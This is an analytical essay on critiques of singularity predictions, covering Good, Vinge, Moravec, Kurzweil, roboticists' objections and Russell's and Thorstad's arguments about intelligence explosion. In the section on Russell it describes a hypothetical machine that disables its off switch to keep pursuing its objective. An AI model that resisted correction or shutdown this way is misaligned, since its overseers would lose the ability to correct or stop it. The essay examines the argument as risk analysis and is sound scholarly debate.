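# Critiques of singularity sensationalism in robotics and AI

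## What the singularity prediction says

The technological singularity is a predicted point after which machine-driven change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. In most versions, the cause is an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a better one at a rising pace. Critics accuse some writers of singularity sensationalism, meaning that they present such an explosion, or a sudden takeover by machines, as nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. The phrase comes from the headline of a 2015 book review in *Nature* by Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley.

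Goldberg opened with *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a May 2014 article in The Independent. In it, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They said an "explosive transition" was possible because no physical law stops matter from computing better than a brain does. Goldberg saw the warning as a sign of collective fear, thought the expectations of the time were exaggerated, and noted that robots still could not reliably clear a dinner table. To some extent, Goldberg and the four scientists were addressing different questions, since the scientists were writing about what is physically possible over the coming decades and the dinner table example was about what robots could do in 2015.

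### Good, Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil

The British mathematician Irving John Good set out the central idea in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), where he wrote that a good enough machine could design an even better one and that an "explosion" would follow. He left open whether it would end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. The best-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still.

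Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow the first ultraintelligent machine, but thought it only "more probable than not" that anyone would build one within the twentieth century. His definition implies that the machine could design a better one, but doesn't specify how much better it would be or how long the next step would take. Most of the later theoretical dispute is about those two quantities.

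In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main difficulty in developing machine intelligence would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one with the potential of a baby Newton only slightly more than that. People could teach this last machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. He guessed the date would be 1978. He added that he might be wrong and that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought a ceiling unlikely. If there were one, people would have to settle for machines that search, translate and write uninspired poetry at great speed.

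Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the singularity its name, though the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of accelerating progress that seemed to approach a singularity in human history. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) tied the term to superhuman intelligence and argued that once such intelligence drives progress, people's existing models of the future stop working. He saw four routes: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Three of the four depend on better hardware, which had improved along a steady curve for decades. Largely because of that trend, he expected the event within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

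Vinge also described what would happen if he was wrong. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the growing complexity of design work. There would be very powerful machines but no intellectual runaway.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar forecast based on machines that see and move. His book *Mind Children* (1988) opens with the belief that robots with human intelligence "will be common within fifty years" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews). In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) predicted human-level machines in 2040 and machines that surpass people in 2050.

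Moravec's magazine article of the same year, *Rise of the Robots*, lays out the calculation behind his prediction. The image-processing layer of the human retina detects edges and motion in about a million small regions, roughly ten times a second in each. Moravec knew from his work on robot vision that one such detection takes a computer at least 100 instructions, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that layer. Scaling up by weight gives, in round numbers, 100 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain, about a million times what a typical personal computer of 1999 could do.

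Closing a millionfold gap in computing power takes twenty doublings. Computing power for a given price was then doubling every year, which would close the gap in twenty years. Moravec allowed thirty or forty years, the time twenty doublings would take at the slower rates he gave for the 1980s and earlier decades. He also said he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked some animal or human skill after their computers matched the whole brain.

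Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled raising his estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain from one trillion operations a second in the 1970s to ten trillion in the 1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s. The date for affordable brain-scale computing stayed at around 2030 after the last increase because the price of computing had begun to fall faster.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, did the most to popularize the idea. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he forecast human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He bases these forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of technology to build the next. He supports the law with charts of progress over long periods. In *Can Intelligence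 Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter called him a master of such plots and warned about how the data behind them are selected. This is a serious concern for charts of historical milestones, because the slope depends partly on who picks the milestones.

### Five claims that travel together

Popular accounts tend to run these authors together into one story. It contains at least five claims:

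1. Machines will one day surpass people at nearly all intellectual work.
2. AI will speed up AI research.
3. The speed-up will be sudden and very large.
4. It will come by a given date.
5. Robots will then displace or destroy people.

Experts accept some of these claims and reject others. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) expected superhuman AI within thirty or forty years but thought runaway self-improvement improbable, partly because being good at a task is different from being able to improve one's own ability at it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks holds that human-level AI is possible in principle but much further off than many commentators believe.

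Good's guess was wrong, because 1978 passed without an ultraintelligent machine, but that did not weaken his argument about machines that design machines. Similarly, a large, measured gain in the speed of AI research would not establish an intelligence explosion, since the difficulty of the remaining problems might grow faster than the speed of research.

The state of robotics matters more to some versions of the prediction than to others. Good expected the explosion to start in science, and the main machines to later design "low-grade robots" that would put people out of work, so clumsy robots today are weak evidence about whether an explosion is coming. Moravec expected the robots to come first. Cleaning machines would create a mass market, sales would fund better robot brains, and after several generations the robots would reason like people. Robots' repeated failures at housework are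 therefore strong evidence against his version. The Independent article is closer to Good's version, since the four scientists imagined AI outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing researchers and manipulating leaders, all of which a machine could do without hands.

Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil also disagree about what would happen to people. Vinge listed physical extinction as one possibility. Moravec foresaw humanity "usurped by its own artificial progeny" and was cheerful about it, because he regarded intelligent robots as humanity's descendants. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines. Goldberg offers partnership between people and computers as the realistic alternative to the singularity, but Vinge described it as a route to the singularity, and probably an easier one than pure AI, so a successful human–machine team is weak evidence for either view.

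Some of the claims depend on others. A sudden speed-up requires a speed-up, and predicting when an event will happen assumes that it will happen. But the whole prediction cannot be more probable than its least probable claim, and it is usually much less probable. If someone gives the first claim a probability of 80%, and each later claim 80% assuming the earlier ones are true, the probability that all five are true is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. That person would have good reason to doubt the prediction as a whole, even though they find each claim likely.

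### Three shapes of growth

The claim of a sudden speed-up concerns the shape of a curve, and writers on the subject often use "exponential" for curves that behave very differently.

In steady exponential growth, a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. If it doubles each period, it runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. The numbers soon become enormous, but the doubling time never changes and the value at any moment is finite, so no point on the curve marks a rupture. Walsh adds that the curve's shape depends on the measuring scale, since the same growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and that there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

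Growth can also level off. Walsh gives the example of a system that keeps improving itself, each time by half as much as the time before. If its intelligence starts at 1 and first rises to 1.5, it then reaches 1.75 and 1.875, but it never doubles to 2, however many times the system improves itself. Many real technologies grow almost exponentially at first and flatten later, and early growth alone may not show whether a technology will flatten.

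The remaining shape outruns any exponential, because the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. Hutter repeats an argument that goes back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research work, and that computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. Speed reaches 2, 4, 8 and 16 at years 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75. The waiting times add up to four years, and these points all lie on the curve

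$$s(t)=\frac{4}{4-t}$$

where *s* is speed relative to the start and *t* is time in years. The formula has no finite value at *t* = 4. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and a point like year four is a singularity in their strict sense.

In the last two examples, ability stays below a fixed limit if each gain is half the previous one, but exceeds any limit within four years if each waiting time is half the previous one. Which example better describes AI research depends on how the difficulty of further progress compares with the extra ability to make it.

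Hutter thinks the laws of physics will likely prevent a strict singularity, in which speed becomes infinite. He also notes that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that progress up to those limits could still transform the world, though engineering obstacles might stop it much earlier. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), then at the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the prediction, likewise required only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. Proof that growth must eventually stop would therefore not refute Good's claim.

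Trend data can also overstate the case for a singularity. In an online chapter summary, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), Moravec described computing power as growing "faster than exponential", since its doubling time had fallen from two years to one over three decades. That is a real departure from a steady exponential, but human engineers did the work throughout, so the figures don't show machines speeding up their own design. The doubling time may also settle at its new value instead of continuing to fall.

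### Bold predictions and sensational ones

The heads of the leading AI companies now use this vocabulary. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast in 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported this remark and a similar one from Elon Musk. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers to speak of "the AI exponential". Axios described the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. That is close to the modest claim that AI speeds up AI research, and in that sense Altman may well be right. But Vinge meant superhuman intelligence and runaway change beyond human control. The Axios article also noted that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure, and that the industry has not reached full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly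 build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance.

A prediction can be bold and wrong without being sensational. Good's prediction of 1978 is an example, because he called it a guess and described the conditions under which it would fail. Three faults make a bold prediction sensational.

Vinge's abstract says without qualification that superhuman intelligence will arrive within thirty years and that the human era will end shortly after. Only the body of the paper gives a range of dates, discusses the difficulty of the software and describes signs that would suggest the prediction is wrong. Hutter and Walsh both quote the abstract.

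Some quotations also omit the condition attached to a prediction. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge includes this condition when he quotes Good, but Walsh, a critic, ends the quotation just before it. Goldberg similarly cut "unless we learn how to avoid the risks" from the end of the four scientists' sentence about the last event in human history, which made a conditional warning read more like a prophecy.

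The third fault is using evidence that does not bear on the claim. A chart of chip performance is evidence about minds only if the author links the two, as Moravec did with the retina, and readers can then dispute that link. Critics also have to connect their evidence to their claims. A robot's failure to clear a table is good evidence against household robots arriving next year, but a critic who uses it to argue against the prospect of machines that do AI research has to show that such research requires the skills the robot lacks.

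## The roboticists' case against singularity sensationalism

Goldberg's review in *Nature* covered three books from 2015. John Markoff, a reporter at The New York Times, told the history of AI and of a rival tradition in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, warned in *Rise of the Robots* that machines were about to eliminate most jobs. David Mindell, who works on remotely controlled robots, argued in *Our Robots, Ourselves* that no machine really works without people. Goldberg mostly agreed with Markoff and Mindell, and treated Ford's book as an example of what was wrong with the popular debate.

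### Progress, jobs and autonomy

Goldberg thought progress in AI and robotics was much less steady than some writers claimed. He accepted that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on examples, had brought surprising advances, and that robots were getting better at sensing and mapping their surroundings. But robots were still limited by Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines can easily do some tasks that are hard for people but have difficulty with everyday perception and handling. Goldberg attributed this mostly to the physics of contact. Engineers can precisely calculate a comet's path because gravity accounts for nearly all of its motion. A coffee mug's path across a tabletop is harder to predict because it depends on friction, which varies from spot to spot, and the mug may tip over or hit a plate.

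This is the best-supported claim in the review because it covers both robots' failures at the dinner table and the reasons for them. But it applies only to machines that handle objects.

Goldberg took from Markoff the contrast between AI and intelligence amplification (IA), the use of computers to extend what people can do. The computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart preferred IA, and his work grew into the field that produced the mouse and graphical interfaces. Markoff also describes how the computer scientist Terry Winograd and the augmented-reality expert Gary Bradski recognized AI's limitations and took up IA. Goldberg found in the book a strong case that AI's success will depend on advances in IA. The history shows that IA succeeded while AI struggled, but it is weaker evidence about what AI could do later, because two researchers' changes of mind reveal little about a technology's limits.

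Ford's book relied heavily on Kurzweil and on Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip, and therefore computing power, grows exponentially. Goldberg replied that some computer scientists regret this "exponential fallacy". They think the success of the integrated circuit has led people to expect endless growth, whereas historians of technology expect the curve to flatten. He didn't name these computer scientists or historians. He also didn't say when or at what level growth would flatten, so his argument doesn't show whether machines will level off below human ability or far above it.

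On jobs, Goldberg accused Ford of assuming that there is a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine does is lost to people. He called this the Luddite fallacy and said it ignores compensation effects. For example, when a machine makes a product cheaper, customers can buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere, and either choice creates work. This is a good reply to the claim that automation must cause unemployment, but it is weaker against Ford's more worrying possibility, since the new work goes to people only if machines can't do it as cheaply. Goldberg also checked Ford's sources for the claim that software would soon cause massive lay-offs among lawyers, journalists and programmers. He found mostly popular magazine articles and, in one case, a conversation with a start-up's marketing director.

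Mindell's book raises the question of what people mean when they call a machine autonomous. Goldberg retells a scene from it in which the oceanographer Robert Ballard and the microbiologist Holger Jannasch went down in a submersible in 1977 and came upon a field of vents on the sea floor. Ballard was looking at the crabs through the window when he noticed that Jannasch had his back to it and was watching the television picture from the craft's camera. Jannasch explained that the view was "better here". Ballard realized that if the picture was better than the window, scientists could watch it in comfort at the surface. Robotic submarines on fibre-optic cables are also more agile, can explore for longer and don't need expensive certification after every modification. In this case, the robot spared scientists the journey without taking over their job.

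Mindell calls the expectation that machines will operate entirely on their own the "myth of full autonomy". A machine may run by itself for a while, but its designers have built their intentions and assumptions into it. He therefore thought Google was wrong to remove the steering wheel from its self-driving car. Google had done so after deciding that drivers trying to take over were the car's least reliable component.

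The claim that people design every machine is close to true by definition, but it doesn't establish that people should always be able to take over. The second claim is a recommendation about safety, and whether it is right depends on how often drivers prevent accidents and how often they cause them. A machine can also carry its designers' assumptions and still run for a long time, and do a lot of damage, before anyone intervenes.

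### Multiplicity

Goldberg ended the review by warning that alarmist writing may hasten the next AI winter, a period when disappointed expectations reduce interest in AI and funding for it. He also thought such writing distracts people from multiplicity, his term for diverse groups of people and machines solving problems together. He had proposed the term in January 2015 in the World Economic Forum's *Will machines make better decisions than humans?*, giving as one example surgical robots that learn repetitive subtasks from surgeons' diverse demonstrations.

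Goldberg's later essay *Multiplicity* gives more everyday examples. A search engine improves because users click on some links and skip others, and a spam filter improves when someone marks an email as spam. If people stopped supplying this input, the systems would soon be out of date. Both systems do depend on people, but a person who clicks on a link has a very different role from an oceanographer who directs a submarine. The concept of multiplicity covers both roles, so examples are easy to find, but it is hard to say what would count against the idea.

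Goldberg's theoretical support comes from ensemble methods, in which several programs produce a joint answer. He cites a proof by Leo Breiman and Adele Cutler about decision trees, programs that classify things by asking a series of simple questions. On complex problems with noisy data, he writes, a sufficiently diverse group of trees always outperforms a single one. A simple case shows why diversity matters. Suppose *n* programs estimate the same quantity without systematic bias, the error of each has variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

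$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Averaging 100 programs whose errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) reduces the variance to a hundredth of its original value. If the correlation is 0.5, the variance falls only to about half, and adding more programs barely reduces it further. If all the programs make the same mistakes, averaging doesn't reduce the variance at all.

But every member of this group is a program. Goldberg also mentions experiments on groups of people, in which diversity mattered more than total IQ. Neither result shows that people and machines together do better than machines alone, as they must if multiplicity is to be an alternative to the singularity. Goldberg acknowledges that scientists don't yet understand multiplicity very well, but he offers no evidence for his claim that AI and robots "cannot replicate" skills such as creativity, curiosity, imagination and empathy.

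### Brooks's seven errors

Goldberg complained about bad predictions, and Brooks (2017) tried to explain where they come from by describing seven ways of thinking that mislead people. Brooks, who once ran MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, was reacting partly to a prediction in a news graphic that robots would cut the number of American grounds and maintenance workers from a million to 50,000 within 10 to 20 years. He said that no robots were doing those jobs at the time.

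The most important error to avoid when reading news about AI is mistaking performance for competence. People judge one another from small samples. If a stranger in a foreign city gives sensible directions, it is reasonable to ask her how to pay on the bus too, because people who know one usually know the other. A machine's abilities need not go together in this way. An image-labelling program in 2017 could correctly label a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who could do that would also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone can eat one, but the program could only label photographs.

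The example is out of date, because general-purpose AI models now answer such questions easily. Brooks also stated that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, which is no longer true. The error he describes is still worth avoiding, because success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the next. Brooks doesn't discuss the reverse error, which is to assume that a machine that can't clear a table must also be bad at mathematics.

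Brooks calls another error "imagining magic", after Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. He imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton would see it play films, light up a dark chapel and do arithmetic very fast, but he wouldn't know how it worked, so he wouldn't know its limits. He might think it could run forever without charging, or turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks people treat future AI the same way. When he doubts that it will be dangerous, they tell him he doesn't understand how powerful it will be, and no evidence could refute that.

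This is a good objection to anyone who gives a future machine whatever powers the story requires. But Newton's ignorance would also lead him to underestimate the phone. Brooks himself asks whether Newton would guess that it lets him talk to people anywhere in the world. Not knowing a technology's limits is a reason for uncertainty in both directions, so it can't by itself show that fears of AI are exaggerated.

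A commenter raised a related objection with Brooks, that similar arguments could be used to dismiss global warming. Brooks replied that there had long been data on warming, while there was "no evidence at all" that superintelligent machines are possible. This is hard to reconcile with his view that human-level AI is possible in principle, unless the human brain is near the limit of how intelligent a physical system can be.

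Brooks calls the third major error "exponentialism", the assumption that a quantity that has been doubling will keep doubling. He illustrates it with iPod storage figures that he once showed to research sponsors. A $400 iPod had 10 gigabytes in 2003, then 20, 40, 80 and 160 over the next four years. Ten more doublings would have brought it to about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the largest iPod on sale that year had 128. Once the device could hold anyone's complete music library, customers had little reason to pay for more storage.

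Brooks listed three ways an exponential trend can fail: it can reach a physical limit, demand can disappear, or the process may never have been exponential. Moore's law lasted because a chip only has to detect whether a charge is present, so engineers could keep halving the number of electrons until so few were left that quantum effects dominated. He saw no comparable process behind AI. Deep learning took thirty years to develop, and he regarded its sudden success as an isolated event, with no law that predicted when the next one would come.

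The two hardware trends complicate Brooks's argument. Gordon Moore had four data points in 1965 and extrapolated for only ten years, yet the trend lasted about fifty, although the doubling time grew from one year to more than two. Brooks had five data points for the iPod, and that trend stopped almost at once. Both looked equally convincing at the start. To tell them apart, a forecaster has to know what is driving the growth, which can't be learned from a list of failed exponentials. The important part of Brooks's argument is therefore his claim that AI has no such driver, which can be tested by measurement.

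The other four errors need less explanation:

- **Misjudging the short and long run.** Roy Amara, a futurist, observed that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The US military nearly cancelled GPS several times before it worked as promised, and it now helps to synchronize the electrical grid. Brooks expects people to underestimate AI too, eventually. But Amara's rule doesn't say when the short run ends, so almost any disappointment is consistent with it.
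- **Suitcase words.** Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer, used this term for words that pack together many meanings. A person "learns" to use chopsticks and "learns" a tune in quite different ways, and a machine that learns may be doing something narrower than either. Press offices then announce the word and drop the qualification.
- **Hollywood scenarios.** Films often add one invention to a world that is otherwise unchanged. In *Blade Runner*, a detective calls an almost human robot from a pay phone. Brooks expects weaker and merely annoying machines to come long before dangerous ones, which would give people time to adapt. This assumes gradual progress, so it can't refute an intelligence explosion, whose defining feature is that the intermediate stages go by quickly.
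- **Speed of deployment.** New software costs almost nothing to copy, but hardware is expensive and people keep it for decades. The US Air Force introduced its B-52H bomber in 1961 and expected in 2017 to fly it until at least 2040. This is a strong reason to doubt forecasts of robots in every home or factory, and a much weaker one to doubt forecasts about AI that works entirely on computers.

Brooks says he can always find two, three or four of these errors in a pundit's argument. He doesn't count how often forecasts that contain them turn out wrong, or look for them in sceptical forecasts. A bad argument can also have a true conclusion, so the list is more useful for questioning a prediction than for rejecting it.

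### Winfield's expectation gaps

Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at UWE Bristol, put part of the blame on his own profession. *A crisis of expectations* (Winfield, 2013) describes three gaps between what people expect of robots and what robots can do. The first is among the public. Winfield suggested that people asked to name a robot will probably say the Terminator or R2-D2, and will take longer to think of a real one.

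Press coverage also departs from the research, because reporters turn modest results into claims that robots think, feel or love. Roboticists contribute to this by using "intelligent robot" among themselves as shorthand for a robot that behaves as if it were intelligent. A journalist who hears that a robot behaves in some limited sense as if it had feelings may report that it has feelings. Most people read little beyond the headline, so each such story widens the gap between what the public believes about robots and what robots can do.

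The remaining gap is among funders. Governments want solutions to serious problems, and the boldest grant proposals tend to win. Robotics also lacked widely accepted benchmarks, so a team could spend three years on a robot and have no way to show it was better than existing ones. Winfield thought that overpromising had become almost obligatory, and that funders might eventually react by closing whole programmes. He cited the precedent of the Lighthill report, after which Britain cancelled nearly all AI research in 1974.

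Winfield's account explains how an AI winter could come about, which Goldberg's warning does not. Funders have an obvious reason to stop paying for research that hasn't delivered what was promised. It is less clear why articles about dangerous superintelligence would make them stop, unless the articles also lead them to expect too much too soon. If Winfield is right, enthusiastic grant applications are at least as much of a problem as frightening newspaper articles. But he was unsure that a robotics winter was coming, since Britain had just named robotics as one of eight strategic technologies.

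### Evidence about robots and evidence about fear

All three roboticists argue from experience and from cases they have chosen, which is good evidence about how machines fail. Brooks's account of slow deployment, for example, draws on his experience selling cleaning robots and visiting factories with decades-old equipment. The same kind of evidence is much weaker for claims about what the public believes. Winfield's question about naming a robot is a thought experiment, and even if people answer as he expects, that would show only that film robots are easier to remember, since a person can think of R2-D2 first and still know that no such robot exists.

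Goldberg's evidence for a "collective fear" is a newspaper article by four scientists. He compares this fear to the "yellow peril", the racist panic of the late nineteenth century in which Americans feared that Chinese immigrants who worked in mines and on railways would take more of their jobs. The comparison is poor, even though both fears involve newcomers who will supposedly take people's work. The panic was wrong and harmful because it treated human beings as a menace based on their race. Fearing robots does them no wrong, and whether the fear is justified depends on what machines can do and how people use them. The comparison assumes that the fear is baseless, which Goldberg needed to show. It also fits his main target badly, since the sentence he quotes from the four scientists is about the end of human history, not jobs.

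His later essay drops the comparison and says that "almost all computer scientists agree" that predictions of AI surpassing general intelligence and taking most jobs are greatly exaggerated, but he cites no survey. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, by the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell, describes two surveys from the period that suggest a more divided profession. In one, Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), surveyed the hundred most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. In the other, by Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who thought the danger exaggerated, 67.5% of respondents put superintelligence more than 25 years away. A researcher could consistently give both answers, and Russell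 himself chose "more than 25 years".

### Replies from Eden and Russell

The critics' opponents also dismiss the sensational headlines. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a self-funded report for a London think tank called the Sapience Project, Amnon Eden (2016) mocked news stories about a "robot uprising". But he objected that critics then attack film plots as if serious writers had proposed them. He wrote that nearly all careful accounts of the singularity reject the idea of machines that come to hate people, and instead describe the danger as indifference. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they hate pigs, and a machine far more intelligent than people might treat people the same way.

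This is a fair reply to some critics, but it doesn't refute the roboticists. Goldberg's arguments about contact physics, jobs and human control don't depend on any film. Brooks ridicules the idea of malevolent machines, but he discusses indifferent ones separately and thinks they are impossible too. Eden also admits that scientists have used films to explain the singularity, and the Independent article was itself a response to the film *Transcendence*. Eden takes some opponents seriously, such as the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts accelerating change and superintelligence but sees no reason to expect a break in history.

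Stuart Russell, one of the four scientists whom Goldberg criticized, has made the more precise argument. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, he called Hollywood's spontaneously evil machines "just silly". His own concern is that engineers usually give a machine an objective and let it find the best way to achieve it, but people can't list everything they care about, so the objective will leave something out. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* (2017) quotes his explanation that if the objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values. For instance, a program told only to minimize a car's travel time would choose the highest possible speed, whatever the effect on fuel or passengers.

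The last step in the argument is that a machine may resist correction. A robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee can't do so once it's switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch, even without malice or a fear of death. The same applies to software alone, which could pursue a badly chosen objective just as well.

Brooks rejected this sort of argument in his 2017 essay, writing that no machine could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal and yet fail to understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, answered that the machine might understand this and still have no reason to stop, because its objective doesn't include avoiding harm. Russell is right. Knowing that an action hurts people is different from being motivated to avoid it, and Brooks's objection treats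 them as the same.

Elsewhere in his essay, Brooks objects more convincingly that people would notice and fix such machines as they developed. Whether they would do so in time depends on how quickly capability grows and how easy the faults are to see, and Russell's argument doesn't establish either. Brooks also doubts that anyone could prove a large AI system safe, since big teams can't prove a 1,000-line program secure against hackers. If he is right, Russell's problem is harder to solve, so this doubt doesn't justify worrying less about it.

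The argument also doesn't depend on a date. As Russell and Dafoe pointed out, Bostrom wrote that he was not claiming AI was on the threshold of a big breakthrough. Russell argues that if an asteroid were due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. The comparison shows why a distant danger can be urgent, but it assumes the danger is certain, and no one can predict superintelligence the way astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path.

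Russell also chooses his examples selectively. He often cites Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" on September 11, 1933, the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent sceptic can be wrong within a day, but like Brooks's GPS story, it doesn't show how often that happens.

Russell has been closer to the roboticists than to Kurzweil on timing. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) did not think general-purpose AI was close, and called it overly optimistic to suppose that more data or computing power would be enough. He also expected no single moment when AI exceeds human intelligence, because machines' abilities vary so much between tasks. The roboticists' doubts about dates and sudden leaps therefore don't refute his argument, which doesn't support any particular date.

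Russell's argument in Scientific American raises a difficulty for multiplicity. He wrote that people and machines can't coexist as teams unless the machines share people's goals. This matters little for the spam filters and robotic submarines in Goldberg's and Mindell's examples, which are limited enough that people can correct them or turn them off. But partnership with machines capable enough to resist correction would work only if someone had already found a way to make them share people's goals.

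## Theory: whether self-improving AI would accelerate without limit

Russell's warning about badly chosen objectives applies to any sufficiently capable machine, however long people take to build one. The singularity prediction adds a claim about speed, which rests mainly on the argument Good published in 1965. That argument has five steps:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
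2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. Each new machine can design a better one in turn.
5. Therefore an intelligence explosion will follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

If a machine is the best that people can build and is a better designer than they are, it is reasonable to expect that it could improve on itself. But this doesn't establish how far or how fast intelligence would rise. Endless improvements can add up to very little, as in Walsh's example, where each gain is half the previous one.

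In a 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that AI (machines as intelligent as people) would lead to AI+ (machines more intelligent than the most intelligent person), and then to AI++ (machines as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse). He relied on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. If each machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the gains never shrink. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would still take 73 generations, so an explosion also requires the generations to follow one another quickly.

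Chalmers's evidence for the thesis was thin. He observed that a relatively small advantage in ability over the average person, who designs nothing of importance, was enough for Alan Turing to design a computer. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Both points are good, and a thesis about what "always" happens needs evidence from the late stages of a technology as well as the early ones.

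### Objections to rapid growth

Walsh argues that faster hardware alone wouldn't make machines more intelligent, since a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. This objection counts against forecasts that infer machine intelligence from chip speeds alone. It has less force against arguments that start with machines that already do research as well as people, because such a machine running ten times as fast would do ten years of thinking in one year. It might not complete ten years of research in that time, though, if its experiments run no faster.

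Walsh also sees no reason why human-level intelligence should be a tipping point, since it is only one range on a spectrum that starts with cockroaches. But one practical reason to expect a change around that level is that human researchers are scarce and take decades to train, while anyone with enough chips can copy a program. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could do the work of at least millions of them, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

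Some of Walsh's evidence is out of date. He wrote in 2016 that people, not deep learning itself, had made every improvement to deep learning algorithms. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system built on a language model, found changes that cut the training time of language models by 1%. The gain is small, but it is the kind that Walsh said had not happened. His arguments from physics and computational complexity still hold, but he grants that the limits they set may be far above human ability.

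Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but rejects the sustained growth that a singularity would then require. In a model by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such claims need extraordinary evidence, and recalls a famous 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The comparison is a fair warning against assuming that growth will continue indefinitely, but growth can go a long way before it levels off. His case is therefore stronger against predictions of machines thousands of times more intelligent than people than against predictions of a few years of very rapid progress.

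Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasting and protein folding. The chess example is weaker evidence than it seems because the rating scale is logarithmic. A player 400 points ahead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. Thorstad's argument is stronger when he asks what it would mean for intelligence to keep pace with computing power. If intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, a claim that is hard to interpret.

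François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, objected to treating intelligence as a quantity inside a machine. In a 2017 essay on the implausibility of an intelligence explosion, he argued that intelligence depends on its setting, which includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture full of tools and knowledge. He also argued that no individual has ever designed a mind greater than their own, and that civilization does that sort of work slowly. On this view, a better brain in the same setting would achieve less than Good supposed.

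This is a strong objection to the idea of a lone machine rewriting its own code, but an AI company would run a very large number of copies. The copies could share results, use software tools and draw on the written record of human science, so they would have much of the setting that Chollet thinks intelligence requires. They would mainly lack experience of the world outside the data centre.

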